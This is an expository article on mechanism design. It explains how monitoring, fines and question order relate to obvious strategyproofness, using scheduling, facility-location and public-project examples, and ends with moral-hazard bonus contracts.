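Monitoring can replace payments if every profitable lie leads to an outcome that exposes it or makes the liar bear the consequences. When a bidder overstates its value for a bundle in order to win it, the designer then inspects that value. But a machine owner who overstates its time to avoid a task has no work to monitor. Koutsoupias's lottery addresses this by leaving every owner some chance of having to do the job it exaggerated, which is also why the task sometimes goes to a slow machine. Programmers who exaggerate how slowly their programs run without memory get the memory, so their claims also go untested. If a profitable lie is neither exposed nor made to harm the liar, the designer also needs payments or waiting times, or must accept a worse result.

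Monitoring also does not compensate anyone for their work. In the lottery, the owner of the 9-hour machine expects 1.56 hours of unpaid work and would stay out if it could. Bidders join because they can only gain, and programmers join because they need their programs to run. But if owners are free to refuse work, a designer who needs it has to pay them. Monitoring then complements the payments by reducing them to the cost of the work.

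## Can monitoring make it obvious that honesty is best?

A truthful mechanism works only if agents realise that honesty is their best choice, and people in laboratory experiments often don't. Second-price payment is strongly truthful, yet bidders who submit sealed bids still misreport what an object is worth to them. They do so less often when the price rises on a clock and each bidder decides when to drop out, although honest bidders would produce the same result in both formats. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2018) traces this finding to experiments that Kagel and colleagues published in 1987. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than truthfulness, *obvious strategyproofness* (OSP), which the clock auction meets and the sealed auction does not.

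### Sealed reports and a falling clock

Suppose the owners of the machines that need 4, 6 and 9 hours each submit one sealed report, and the designer pays the winner the second-lowest report. The owner of the 4-hour machine has to compare reports case by case to see that honesty is best. If the lowest rival report is 4.5, an honest report earns 0.5 and a report of 5.9 earns nothing. If the lowest rival report is 9, both earn 5, and if it is 3, both earn nothing. An honest report never earns less, but an owner who doesn't separate the cases sees only that it might earn nothing and that a report of 5.9 might earn 5.

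Now suppose the designer announces a price of 10 and lowers it steadily. Owners may leave at any moment but cannot return, and the last one remaining does the task at the current price. The 9-hour owner leaves at 9, the 6-hour owner leaves at 6, and the 4-hour owner gets the task for 6, as before. When the price is 8, the 4-hour owner can leave and get zero, or stay and get at least zero, since it can still leave at 4. Once the price is below 4, staying can bring only zero or a loss. The owner can therefore decide when to leave without thinking about its rivals' costs.

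A mechanism is OSP if, at every point where an agent makes a choice, the worst result of honest play from then on is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Let *r* and *r*′ be any two lists of rivals' types that fit what has happened so far. Then OSP requires

*u*(honest play, rivals *r*) ≥ *u*(any deviation, rivals *r*′).

Truthfulness requires this only when *r* and *r*′ are the same list, so every OSP mechanism is truthful. The reverse is false, because the sealed second-price auction is truthful but not OSP. The revelation principle also fails for OSP, because replacing the clock with a single round of reports loses the property. A designer therefore has to choose the order of the questions as well as the outcomes and payments.

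Li proved that a strategy passes this test exactly when agents who cannot reason case by case can recognise it as dominant. *Obvious Strategyproofness, Bounded Rationality and Approximation* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2022) illustrates such agents with a game in which three agents in turn declare a low or a high cost, giving eight possible endings. The first agent sees only that "low" leads to one of four endings and "high" to one of the other four. A fully rational agent would also compare the two endings that could follow each combination of declarations by the other agents. Li's agents are otherwise ordinary. They know their own costs and the possible results, and they prefer more money to less.

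The experiments fit this account, but they compare whole auction formats, so they cannot show that weak case-by-case reasoning is the only cause of the difference. OSP also gives some protection against collusion, since no coalition can lie in a way that makes every member better off. That protection ends once members can pay one another, because the winner can then pay the 6-hour owner to leave the clock early, which raises the winner's price.

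### What OSP costs without monitoring

For some problems, the designer loses nothing by requiring OSP. Ferraioli and Ventre (2023), in *On the Connection between Greedy Algorithms and Imperfect Rationality*, recall a result for problems in which each agent has a single cost and is either selected or not. The OSP mechanisms for these problems are essentially those that accept the cheapest agents one after another, or reject the most expensive ones one after another. For example, both procedures find the cheapest network that links a set of towns. The falling clock is the version that rejects the most expensive agents.

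Scheduling on related machines is harder because a machine can get any amount of work. Truthful mechanisms can still achieve the shortest makespan. But in 2017 Ferraioli and Ventre proved that no OSP mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint can guarantee an approximation ratio below 2, even with unlimited computation.

The proof uses only two machines and two identical jobs. It starts with the optimal rule, which gives both jobs to a machine that is more than twice as fast as the other, and otherwise gives each machine one job. By the Archer-Tardos formula, a machine must be paid twice its rival's cost per job if it gets one job, and 2.5 times that cost if it gets both. The table shows the profit of an owner whose machine takes 1 hour per job.

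| Rival's hours per job | Owner reports 1 | Owner reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one job, paid 2: gain of 1 | no job: zero |
| 5 | both jobs, paid 12.5: gain of 10.5 | one job, paid 10: gain of 9 |

Honesty is better in each row, so the mechanism is truthful. But the worst result of honesty is a gain of 1 and the best result of lying is a gain of 9, so the mechanism is not OSP.

The same happens under any rule with a ratio *k* below 2. When both machines are equally fast, the rule must give each one job, because putting both on one machine would double the makespan. The payment for that job equals the highest cost at which the machine would still get some work. This threshold is at least 2/*k* times the rival's cost, because below that level giving both jobs to the rival would take too long. It is at most 2*k* times the rival's cost, because above that level giving the machine any job would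 take too long. So if both machines have a cost of 1, an honest owner receives less than 4 and gains less than 3. If the owner instead claims a cost of 5 and the rival's cost is 5, the owner receives more than 5 and gains more than 4.

A clock, or any other sequence of questions, doesn't help, because some owner must be the first to reveal whether its cost is 1 or 5 while knowing nothing about the other owner. A designer who never asked would have to fix the assignment in advance, and the makespan could be 2.5 times the best possible or worse.

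### How many costs are possible?

This proof assumes that payments must work for every possible cost. If the designer knows that each machine needs either 1 or 5 hours per job, it can pay a flat 5 per job. An honest 1-hour owner then gets at least one job and gains at least 4, while a 1-hour owner who claims 5 gets at most one job and gains at most 4. A 5-hour owner breaks even whatever it reports. The optimal rule is therefore OSP, and Ferraioli and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of machines and identical jobs when each machine has two possible costs.

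The limit of 2 applies again when there is a third possible cost, and the proof makes no assumption about payments. Suppose a job takes each machine 1, 5 or 25 hours, and the designer wants a ratio below 2. The first informative question must separate 5 from 25, or 1 from 5.

- If it separates 5 from 25, an owner who answers 25 might face a rival that also needs 25, and must then get one job. An owner who answers 5 might face a rival that needs 1, and must then get none. To keep the 25-hour owner honest, the designer must pay at least 25 more for one job than for none. To keep the 5-hour owner honest, it must pay at most 5 more.
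- If it separates 1 from 5, an owner who answers 5 might face a rival that needs 25, and must then get both jobs. An owner who answers 1 might face an equally fast rival, and must then get one job. The extra payment for the second job would have to be at least 5 and at most 1.

In both cases, an owner who claims a higher cost may end up with more work. The cycle test rules this out within a single list of rivals' reports, and for OSP it rules it out across all the lists that are still possible. (The paper asks only that each cost be more than twice the one below, but this argument needs a factor of four. With costs of 1 and 3, giving each machine one job takes 3 hours instead of 2, which is still within the allowed ratio.)

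The loss grows with the number of machines. Suppose there are 100 machines, 100 identical jobs and three possible costs that are very far apart. The mechanism must begin by asking whether an owner has the highest cost. It cannot begin by asking about the lowest, because an owner with the middle cost might turn out to be much faster than everyone else and have to do all the jobs, while one with the lowest cost might have many equals and do only some. It must give no work to an owner who says yes to having the highest cost, because an owner who says no might get none. After 90 owners have said yes, ten machines remain for 100 jobs. If their owners also have the highest cost, each machine does ten jobs, whereas the best schedule would give one job to each of the 100 machines.

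This argument gives a lower bound of √*n* on the ratio for *n* machines. Ferraioli and colleagues match this bound almost exactly for three possible costs, with a mechanism that eliminates the slowest machines until about √*n* are left, then searches for the fastest of those.

Ferraioli and Ventre later showed that the limit rises to at least *n*/2 + 1 with four possible costs and to *n* with five or more. For 100 machines, the limits are 1, 10, at least 51, and 100 as the number of possible costs rises from two to five. A simple way to achieve a ratio of *n* is to auction the whole batch as one task in a clock auction and give it to the fastest machine. With five possible costs, no OSP mechanism without monitoring can guarantee a better ratio.

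For agents who can reason case by case about the possible reports of *k* rivals, Ferraioli and Ventre prove a limit of (√(*k*² + 4*n*) − *k*)/2, using three possible costs. The limit falls slowly as *k* grows. With 100 machines, it is 10 when *k* is 0 and 6.2 when *k* is 10. It falls to 2 only when *k* is 48, and to 1 when *k* is 99, which covers every rival. Allowing more possible costs cannot lower the limit.

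### Placing a facility on a line

The second problem in the 2017 paper concerns residents who live along a line and each want a facility, such as a clinic, as close to home as possible. The designer wants to minimise the total distance. Placing the facility at the median of the reported homes does this, and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that this rule is truthful without payments. If five residents live at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10, the facility goes to 3. The resident at 7 cannot pull it closer, because any report of 3 or more leaves it at 3 and any lower report moves it further away.

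The median rule is not OSP. If the resident at 7 is honest, all the others might live at 0, and the facility would be 7 away. If the resident claims to live at 6, all the others might live at 6, and the facility would be 1 away.

An alternative is to ask one resident where they live and put the facility there. This dictatorship is OSP, because the dictator gets the facility next door by answering honestly and the others report nothing. In the worst case, the other *n* − 1 residents live together somewhere else, and the total distance is *n* − 1 times the best possible. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that no OSP mechanism without monitoring can guarantee a better ratio, even if it uses payments.

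The argument again concerns the first resident whose answer matters. At some point *c* on the line, the mechanism treats a claim to live at *c* differently from a claim to live at *c* + *δ*, a tiny step to the right. Consider two situations:

- The resident claims *c* + *δ* and everyone else lives at *c*. A ratio below *n* − 1 requires the facility to be to the left of *c* + *δ*.
- The resident claims *c* and everyone else lives far to the right.

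Suppose that in the second situation the facility is placed beyond *c* + *δ*, towards the crowd. It is then a full *δ* closer to a home at *c* + *δ* than to a home at *c*, while the facility in the first situation is not. So if the payments lead a resident at *c* to prefer the second situation, a resident at *c* + *δ* prefers it too. But OSP requires the resident at *c* + *δ* to prefer the first situation, which honesty could lead to. The facility must therefore stay beside the lone resident in the second situation, and everyone else must travel almost the whole way. Shrinking *δ* brings the ratio as close to *n* − 1 as desired.

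### One round of reports is enough with monitoring

First-price payments with monitoring of over-reports remove all these limits. As shown earlier, honesty then yields exactly zero and no lie yields more, whatever the others report. The worst result of honesty is therefore at least as good as the best result of any lie, which is all that OSP requires. In the example with two machines and two jobs, all four entries in the table become zero.

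The proof works because an honest agent always gets the same utility. In any truthful mechanism with this property, lying can't yield more than that amount, whatever the agent's rivals report, so even the best result of lying is no better than honesty.

As with truthfulness, the argument holds for any allocation rule, so the ratio is the same as if the designer knew every cost. Each agent answers one question. The agents can answer in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and later agents may see earlier reports. Li's constructions typically need a short list of possible costs, but this mechanism does not.

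Payments that give agents a strict incentive to be honest usually stop honesty from being obviously best. For example, the scaled VCG payment with monitoring pays the winner its report *b* plus half the difference between *b* and the lowest rival report. If that rival report is 5, an owner who needs 4 hours and reports honestly gains 0.5. If the owner reports 5 and the lowest rival report is 9, it gains 2. The payment is truthful, but an owner who cannot reason case by case may be tempted to report 5 for the possible gain of 2. Reducing the bonus to 1% of the difference reduces the gains to 0.01 and 0.04, which makes the temptation trivial but does not remove it.

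### Charging residents instead of paying them

First-price payments would reimburse all residents for their travel to the facility. A designer may have no money for that, so Ferraioli and Ventre also give a version that charges residents, for example through a subscription fee. They call it the *interval mechanism*. It requires a line of known length, puts the facility at the median and charges each resident

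charge = (length of the line) − (distance from the reported home to the facility).

On a line of length 10 with residents at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10, the facility is at 3 and the charges are 7, 8, 10, 6 and 3. Each honest resident's travel cost and charge add up to 10, wherever the others live. If the resident at 7 claims to live at 10, the charge falls from 6 to 3, but monitoring raises the travel cost the resident must bear from 4 to 7, so the total is still 10. If the resident claims to live at 3, the travel cost is still 4 and the charge is 10, for a total of 14. Since honesty always costs 10 and no lie costs less, the mechanism is OSP. It also finds the best location.

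This places a heavy burden on residents. Someone who lives at 5 is never more than 5 from the facility but still bears a burden of 10. If residents could refuse to take part, the mechanism would work only if the service were worth at least 10 to each of them.

The designer can reduce some charges by asking residents one at a time. If the first three of the five all say they live at 3, the median will be 3 whatever the last two say, so those two need not pay anything. *Approximation Guarantee of OSP Mechanisms*, by Ferraioli and Ventre, develops this idea into an optimised interval mechanism. When residents report their homes directly and the designer never pays them, no other optimal OSP mechanism gives every resident a lower total charge, summed over all possible cases. At least ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 residents are still charged the full length of the line. Questions that reveal homes more gradually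 cannot always avoid this, since every optimal OSP mechanism of this kind has at least one case where its charges are as high.

Monitoring without money does not help here. Suppose the first resident to answer lives at 7. If the resident is honest, everyone else may live very far away, and a ratio below *n* − 1 requires the facility to move towards them. If the resident claims to live at 6 and everyone else does live at 6, the facility goes there and the resident travels a distance of 1. Monitoring can't lengthen that journey, because the claimed journey is zero, which is shorter than the true one. The worst outcome of honesty is therefore worse than the best outcome of lying, so honesty is not obviously best. On an unlimited line, the best ratio is still *n* − 1, which a dictatorship achieves.

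### Does OSP need monitoring?

*Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* was published in 2017, and the claim in its title has become stronger since then for the two problems it studies. In 2017, the known loss for scheduling without monitoring was a factor of 2, which many designers could accept. The later limit of *n* means they can do little better than giving all the work to one machine.

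The claim does not extend to every problem. A designer with a single task can use a clock, and a designer whose machines have two possible costs can pay a flat rate. When the designer is buying a path, whether the claim holds depends on the network. Ferraioli and colleagues study two separate paths where each edge has one of two possible costs. If one path is a single edge, as in the earlier example with a rival path of cost 10, an unmonitored OSP mechanism can always find the cheapest path.

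Monitoring cannot make it obvious that honesty is best if both paths have two edges. Suppose each edge costs 1 or 5. An honest owner with a cost of 1 might lose because its partner costs 5 and both rivals cost 1. An owner who claims 5 might win because its partner costs 1 and both rivals cost 5. No payment for winning can then keep both types of owner honest. If the paths have different numbers of edges, both greater than one, whether monitoring can do this depends on how far apart the two costs are.

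Probabilistic detection with large fines is an alternative to monitoring over-reports. Ferraioli and Ventre argue that reimbursing agents is more natural than "extravagantly large fees", which a designer might be unable to enforce. Their paper's title mentions only monitoring, but for placing a facility, monitoring works only together with payments or charges.

The agents also have to understand the monitoring. In a clock auction, an owner needs to know only its own cost and the current price. Under first-price payments with monitoring, it must believe that the designer will hold it to every hour it claims, and that it cannot use those hours for anything else. If the owner of the 4-hour machine thinks the designer might forget to check, it sees a possible gain of 4.9 from reporting 8.9, while an honest report is certain to earn it zero.

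In this case, a fine can restore ordinary truthfulness but not OSP. If the designer checks 90% of the time and charges a fine of 1 for each exaggeration it catches, the owner loses 0.41 on average by reporting 8.9. OSP still fails because the best result of lying is a gain of 4.9. Under Li's definition, as Ferraioli and colleagues note, a randomised OSP mechanism is a lottery over mechanisms that are each OSP on their own, so the check must not fail in any draw. Results on OSP with random checks must therefore let agents average over the chance of being caught.

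Even with perfect enforcement, exaggeration passes the same test as honesty, because it also yields zero in every case. Leaving a clock auction too early fails the test, since the owner gives up possible gains for nothing. First-price payments with monitoring therefore remove the visible reason to lie but, unlike a clock auction, don't give owners a visible reason to be honest.

The laboratory evidence doesn't settle whether people would see even that much, because it compares clock auctions with sealed bids and involves no monitoring. Ferraioli and Ventre prove their results without testing them on people. To a contractor, a sealed report for which the designer pays the reported amount looks like an ordinary tender, where it makes sense to pad the price.

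## How much monitoring does a step-by-step mechanism need?

First-price payments make honesty obviously best in a single round of reports, but they require money. Koutsoupias's lottery allocates one task without money, and its expected time is at most (*n* + 1)/2 times the best possible. However, it isn't OSP, because an honest owner's worst case can be worse than a liar's best case. An honest 4-hour owner with extremely slow rivals will almost certainly have to work the full 4 hours. If it instead claims 6 hours and its only rival needs 1, it has a 1 in 12 chance of getting the task and expects to work for half an hour.

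A designer who can't use payments can try asking questions in stages, as a clock auction does. But the questions may stop before every owner has revealed an exact cost. For example, if the first owner says that its machine needs 4 hours and the designer then assigns the task, the other owners have declared nothing. Monitoring of over-reports needs a declared cost to hold each owner to, and Ferraioli and Ventre's 2017 definition of monitoring is for agents who declare one.

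### Holding owners to the highest cost they have not ruled out

Kyropoulou and Ventre (2025), in *Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms without Money for Scheduling*, propose *max-monitoring*, which makes an agent that gets a task spend the longest time consistent with its answers. Suppose every machine needs 4, 6 or 9 hours for a task. An owner who has only denied needing 4 hours must then spend 9 hours on the task if assigned it.

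In their mechanism, the designer asks each owner in turn whether its machine needs the lowest cost on the list. If they all say no, the designer asks about the next cost, and so on up to the second highest. The first "yes" ends the questions. If that owner admitted a cost of *c*, and the highest cost on the list is *h*, the designer gives it the task with probability

*h* / (*h* + *c*(*n* − 1)),

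and each of the others gets it with probability *c* / (*h* + *c*(*n* − 1)). If nobody says yes, all the machines have equal chances. The table shows the result for three machines.

| Questions stop when | Chance for the owner who said yes | Its expected hours | Chance for each other owner | Its expected hours if held to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an owner admits to 4 hours | 52.9% | 2.12 | 23.5% | 2.12 |
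| an owner admits to 6 hours | 42.9% | 2.57 | 28.6% | 2.57 |
| nobody says yes | (none) | (none) | 33.3% | 3.00 |

In each row, an owner who truthfully said yes expects the same hours as an owner whom the designer holds to 9, and these hours rise as the questions go on. A 4-hour owner who says yes expects 2.12 hours, whatever its rivals' costs are. If it says no, at best a rival admits to 4 hours, which also leaves it with 2.12. A 6-hour owner who claims 4 hours has a 52.9% chance of 6 hours' work, or 3.18 hours on average, but expects at most 2.57 hours if it answers honestly. The mechanism is therefore OSP.

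When the fastest machine needs *c* hours, the expected time is at most *n* times the hours in the matching row. The expected time is therefore at most *nh* / (*h* + ℓ(*n* − 1)) times the best time, where *h* and ℓ are the highest and lowest costs on the list. This factor is always below *n*. It is 1.59 in the example, and 9.2 for ten machines with costs ranging from 1 to 100.

Kyropoulou and Ventre show that no OSP mechanism without money can do better when each machine has two possible costs that are far enough apart. Suppose each machine needs either 1 hour or *h* hours. If only one machine is fast, the designer must give it the task with a high probability *p*. The other *n* − 1 machines share the remaining probability, so at least one of them gets the task with probability at most (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). If that machine were the only fast one, its owner would expect *p* hours of work by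 being honest. By claiming the machine is slow, the owner could at best face a fast rival and expect *h*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) hours. OSP requires that *p* be no larger than this, so *p* can be at most the probability the mechanism uses.

By this argument, when rivals are very slow, each slow machine's expected work must be almost a full hour, so the total approaches *n* hours. Under ordinary truthfulness, half an hour for each slow machine is enough. Moving from truthfulness to OSP therefore less than doubles the guaranteed ratio if the designer can use max-monitoring.

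### Why no milder rule works

Suppose each of two machines needs 1, 10 or 10,000 hours to do a task. If one machine is far faster than the other, a designer who wants a low ratio must give it the task with probability close to 1.

This forces the designer to ask both owners whether they need only 1 hour before asking about anything else. Suppose the designer instead asked the first owner whether it needs 10 hours or 10,000 while the rival might still need 1. An honest 10-hour owner might face a 10,000-hour rival and have to do nearly all of the 10 hours. If it claimed 10,000, it might face a 1-hour rival, and its expected work would then have to be only a few hours to keep the task from taking far longer than 1 hour on average.

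Now suppose the designer holds an owner who denies needing 1 hour to only 10 hours, which is milder than max-monitoring.

- The first owner's machine needs 1 hour. If it says so, it may have to do almost the whole hour. If it denies it and the second owner then admits to 1 hour, the first owner must still expect about an hour of work, or the lie would look attractive. At 10 hours for the task, it needs a chance of about 1 in 10.
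- The second owner's machine needs 10 hours. If it is honest and the first machine needs 10,000, it has to do almost all of the 10 hours. If it claims 1 hour, its chance of getting the task is at most about 9 in 10, so it expects about 9 hours.

The second owner's best result from lying is better than its worst result from honesty. By Kyropoulou and Ventre's formula, no OSP mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 99 in this case, and this minimum grows without limit as the highest cost rises. With max-monitoring, a 1 in 10,000 chance is enough to deter the first owner, and the ratio stays below 2.

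The designer therefore must not let owners finish their declarations. In the three-machine example, suppose a 4-hour owner denies needing 4 hours, a rival admits to 4, and the designer then asks everyone else for an exact cost. The first owner can say 6 and expect 1.41 hours of work instead of 2.12. When there are three or more widely spaced costs, the same problem prevents any mechanism in which the designer always learns every exact cost from being OSP. The probabilities in Koutsoupias's lottery depend on every owner's exact cost, so no sequence of questions can turn it into an OSP mechanism.

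### The honest owner who was never asked

Suppose the owners of the 4-, 6- and 9-hour machines are all honest and the 4-hour owner answers first. The 6-hour owner never gets to speak but has a 23.5% chance of having to do the task. If the designer applied max-monitoring to everyone, this owner would have to work for 9 hours if it got the task, even though it never lied.

Kyropoulou and Ventre avoid this by assuming that the designer can recognise honest owners from their work. A machine that finishes in 6 hours is consistent with an owner who said nothing, so the designer releases it. If a machine finishes in 4 hours after its owner denied needing 4, the designer knows the owner lied and holds the machine for the full 9 hours.

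The assumption fails if owners can work slowly. A 4-hour owner who lied could spend 6 hours on the task, pass as honest and expect 1.41 hours of work. The designer would then have to hold everyone, including honest owners, to 9 hours. The mechanism remains OSP with the same guaranteed ratio, but the expected time for the three machines rises from 5.65 to 6.35 hours, compared with 5.43 in Koutsoupias's lottery.

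The burden also depends on how the designer draws up the list. If the designer included 1,000 hours just in case, an owner who had not been asked would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting the task, but could have to spend 1,000 hours on it.

Kyropoulou and Ventre call their rule "particularly harsh" and defend it partly by arguing that nothing milder works. They also argue that owners who accept unpaid work must already be in a weak position relative to the designer, and would probably accept its rules. They say that someone the designer has caught lying has lost the right to be believed about anything else.

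They compare the rule to tax law. New Zealand taxes interest at a higher "non-declaration rate" if savers don't give their tax number. In Italy, the tax office could presume that a business reporting an unusually low income had earned the average for its sector, and the business then had to prove otherwise.

Both systems are milder than max-monitoring. BNZ, a New Zealand bank, deducts 45% from savers without a tax number, but customers who have chosen too high a rate can recover the excess at the end of the year, whereas an owner cannot recover hours of work. The Italian rule presumed an average, not a maximum, and allowed the business to present evidence. According to PwC's *Tax administration*, reliability indices replaced this system of sector studies from the 2018 tax year. ANSA's *Tax service to do away with sector study* (2016) reported that the Treasury planned to reward businesses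 that scored well with faster refunds and fewer checks.

These taxpayers also differ in that they chose to withhold information, as Kyropoulou and Ventre acknowledge. The 6-hour owner would have given its cost if the designer had asked.

### More than one task

The designer can run the mechanism separately for each task. With two possible costs, this keeps the makespan below *n*² times the optimum, while a truthful mechanism with ordinary monitoring guarantees a factor of *n*. The task-by-task approach is OSP only if owners consider each task in isolation. If the designer allocates tasks one after another and owners consider them all together, the combined mechanism may not be OSP, even if each part is.

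For two tasks, two machines and two possible costs, Kyropoulou and Ventre find a mechanism with a ratio of at most 2. The designer questions only one owner and assigns it every task it reports at the low cost ℓ, and each task it reports at the high cost *h* with probability ℓ/*h*. An honest owner therefore expects 2ℓ hours of work whatever its costs are, and lying cannot reduce that. This approach fails with three widely spaced costs, because the designer also needs to know how fast the other machine is. The best possible ratio for many tasks remains unknown.

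### Checks and fines instead

In 2018, Ferraioli and Ventre replaced monitoring with probabilistic detection, where the designer fines the liars it catches and uses no other payments. Agents consider their expected payoff, given the chance of being caught.

If the designer can check every agent, it can make any allocation rule OSP with one round of reports. Suppose an agent's value for the outcome always lies within a range of width *R*. Lying can then beat honesty by at most *R*, so an expected fine of *R* deters every lie. If the fine is *γR*, the designer needs to check each agent with probability only 1/*γ*, or *n*/*γ* of the *n* agents on average.

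Suppose a designer wants to put a clinic at the median location of 100 residents on a line of length 10. Each resident's loss is their distance to the clinic, so *R* is 10. With a fine of 10, the designer must check everyone; a fine of 20 halves the number of checks, and a fine of 1,000 reduces it to one on average. Residents already have no reason to lie under the median rule, so here the fines only make it obvious that honesty is their best strategy.

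The designer can lower the fines if a check reveals more about the liar. Suppose the clinic is at 6 and the designer catches a resident who lives 1 away from it. The resident's home must be at 5 or 7, so the clinic could have been at most 7 away if the resident had been honest. Lying can have looked better than honesty by at most 6. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine of 60 is enough, compared with 90 if the designer had to allow for a distance of 10.

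Ferraioli and Ventre point out that these fines are only threats, because honest agents never pay them. This is true only if the checks never flag an honest agent by mistake.

### When the designer cannot check everyone

The designer may have too few inspectors or tracking devices to monitor every agent. Ferraioli and Ventre show how much this shortage matters using a *public project problem*. A town wants to build a bridge only if at least *c* of its *n* residents value it highly. Each resident values it at either 1 or a tiny positive amount, and the town cannot charge anyone for it.

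A resident who values the bridge at 1 might say so and still not get it, because everyone else might value it little. If the resident claims to value it little, the town might build it anyway, because enough others might want it. The worst result of honesty is 0 and the best result of lying is 1, so honesty isn't obviously best. The resident has no actual reason to lie, because a vote for the bridge can never prevent it. But under OSP, the town must still be able to check people who claim to value the bridge little.

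The town can skip these checks only when one more high value would be enough to build the bridge, or when so few residents remain that a false answer would certainly stop it. Suppose there are 101 residents, the threshold is 11, and exactly 11 residents value the bridge highly. The town must keep checking until it has found ten of them. If it asks residents in random order, it finds the tenth after asking 85 people on average. In the same situation with 10,001 residents and a threshold of 101, it has to question about 98% of them on average.

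Ferraioli and Ventre prove that no other order does better in every case, so the share of residents the town must check approaches 100% as the town grows. This remains true even if residents ignore gains smaller than some fixed amount below 1, if the town knows how likely each resident is to want the bridge, or if its decision only has to be right in the limit.

Ordinary truthfulness needs far fewer checks. In *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) give the example of placing a clinic halfway between the two outermost homes. The designer needs to check only those two residents. If either has lied, the designer ignores that report and starts again with the rest. For a choice among *m* outcomes, their mechanism needs about ln(*m*)/*ε* checks to get within a fraction *ε* of the best total value, if agents ignore gains of about *ε*. With ten outcomes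 and an *ε* of 5%, that is about 46 checks, however many agents there are.

These savings come from checking only the agents whose reports turn out to matter. OSP can rule out these savings, because a lie might go unchecked in some situation where the outcome is also good for the liar.

### Making each report matter less

Ferraioli and Ventre nearly match their lower bound with a method from *differential privacy*. A calculation is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result only by a small factor, so the result reveals little about that person.

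The same property weakens the incentive to lie, because an agent whose report barely affects the outcome has little to gain from a false one. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) uses this idea to design mechanisms without payments. It relies on the *exponential mechanism*, which scores each outcome based on the reports and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(*β* × score). Raising *β* makes the best outcome more likely but also increases the influence of each report.

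Limiting the influence of one report isn't enough for obvious strategyproofness (OSP), because OSP compares an agent's worst outcome from telling the truth with their best outcome from lying, and all the rivals' reports can differ between the two cases. Ferraioli and Ventre therefore check all but a few agents and use fines to deter them from lying. Only the unchecked agents' reports can then differ between the two cases.

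Suppose 10,000 residents choose between two sites for a clinic, and each site's score is the share of residents who prefer it. The designer checks 9,990 of them and sets *β* to 50. The ten unchecked residents can change each score by at most 0.001, and therefore the probability of either site by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A resident who values the preferred site at 1 and the other at 0 can therefore gain at most 0.11 by lying.

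If 60% prefer one site, the designer picks the other about once in 22,000 draws. If only 52% prefer it, the designer picks the other 12% of the time. To leave 100 residents unchecked while keeping the same limit on gains, the designer would have to lower *β* to 5, and would then pick the less popular site 27% of the time even with a 60–40 split. As the number of agents grows, the designer can leave more of them unchecked and still get close to the best outcome, but the unchecked share of the total must shrink.

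In such a mechanism, lying is also nearly optimal, since no report makes much difference. Nissim and colleagues solve this by occasionally choosing an outcome at random and requiring agents to act as if their reports were true. For example, a designer might open clinics at random sites and require each resident to use the one nearest to the home they declared. A false address can then send a resident to the wrong clinic. Ferraioli and Ventre add this step to their own mechanism, which makes it exactly OSP on average when there are enough agents. They leave open whether a designer could avoid forcing agents' choices in this way, and whether a deterministic mechanism could do the same.

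## How should pay depend on an imperfect signal of effort?

An agent can report its cost honestly, win the job and then neglect it, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The designer sees only a signal of effort, such as a customer's rating or a test of the finished work, that is more likely to be good if the agent tried.

### The cheapest bonus

Suppose effort costs the agent 10, and the signal is good with probability 0.8 if the agent makes the effort and 0.4 if it does not. The agent cares only about its average earnings, and limited liability prevents the designer from paying it less than zero. If the designer pays a bonus *w* after a good signal and nothing after a bad one, the agent works if 0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*. The smallest bonus that works is therefore

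*w* = (effort cost) / (chance of a good signal with effort − chance without) = 10 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 25.

The designer pays 20 on average for effort that costs the agent 10. The agent keeps the other 10 because it could earn that much on average by shirking and hoping for a good signal. If a sharper signal is good only 10% of the time without effort, the bonus falls to about 14.3 and the average payment to about 11.4.

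The average payment equals the effort cost divided by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability of a good signal without effort divided by its probability with effort. If the signal is good 8% of the time with effort and 1% without, the average payment is therefore also 11.4, although the bonus is now 143.

With several signals about an agent who either works or shirks, the designer should pay for the result with the highest *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability if the agent works divided by its probability if the agent shirks (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*). The table applies this rule to independent readings that are each good with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if the agent shirks.

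| Designer pays if | Chance with effort | Chance without | Bonus | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only reading is good | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| at least one of two is good | 0.96 | 0.64 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| both of two are good | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20.8 | 13.3 |
| all three of three are good | 0.51 | 0.06 | 22.3 | 11.4 |

Paying only for a perfect record is the cheapest rule, although with three readings a hard-working agent goes unpaid almost half the time. An agent who fails one check gets the same as one who fails them all. *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem* (Demougin and Fluet, 1998) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a single pass-or-fail bonus is the cheapest way to pay a risk-neutral agent, however many signals there are. If effort can vary continuously, the bonus equals the cost of a little more effort divided by the resulting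 increase in the chance of passing.

The designer can't induce some levels of effort, whatever the payments. Suppose the agent could also work at half strength, at a cost of 8 and with a 0.6 chance of a good signal. Tossing a coin between full effort and none gives the same chance at an average cost of 5, so no payments can make half strength the agent's best choice. Dütting and colleagues restate a 1991 theorem by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz that the designer can induce an action if and only if no mixture of the other actions gives every result the same chance at a lower average cost.

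### Agents who can lose money or dislike risk

The agent's gain of 10 comes from limited liability. If the agent can lose money, the designer can subtract 10 from both payments, so the agent receives 15 after a good signal and owes 10 after a bad one. The agent still has a reason to work, and the designer pays 10 on average. If the agent can lose at most 4, the average payment is 16.

Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded that monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk brings no gain. Their result requires that the agent can bear any loss. Monitoring becomes valuable if the agent dislikes risk, because the designer then has to compensate the agent for uncertain pay.

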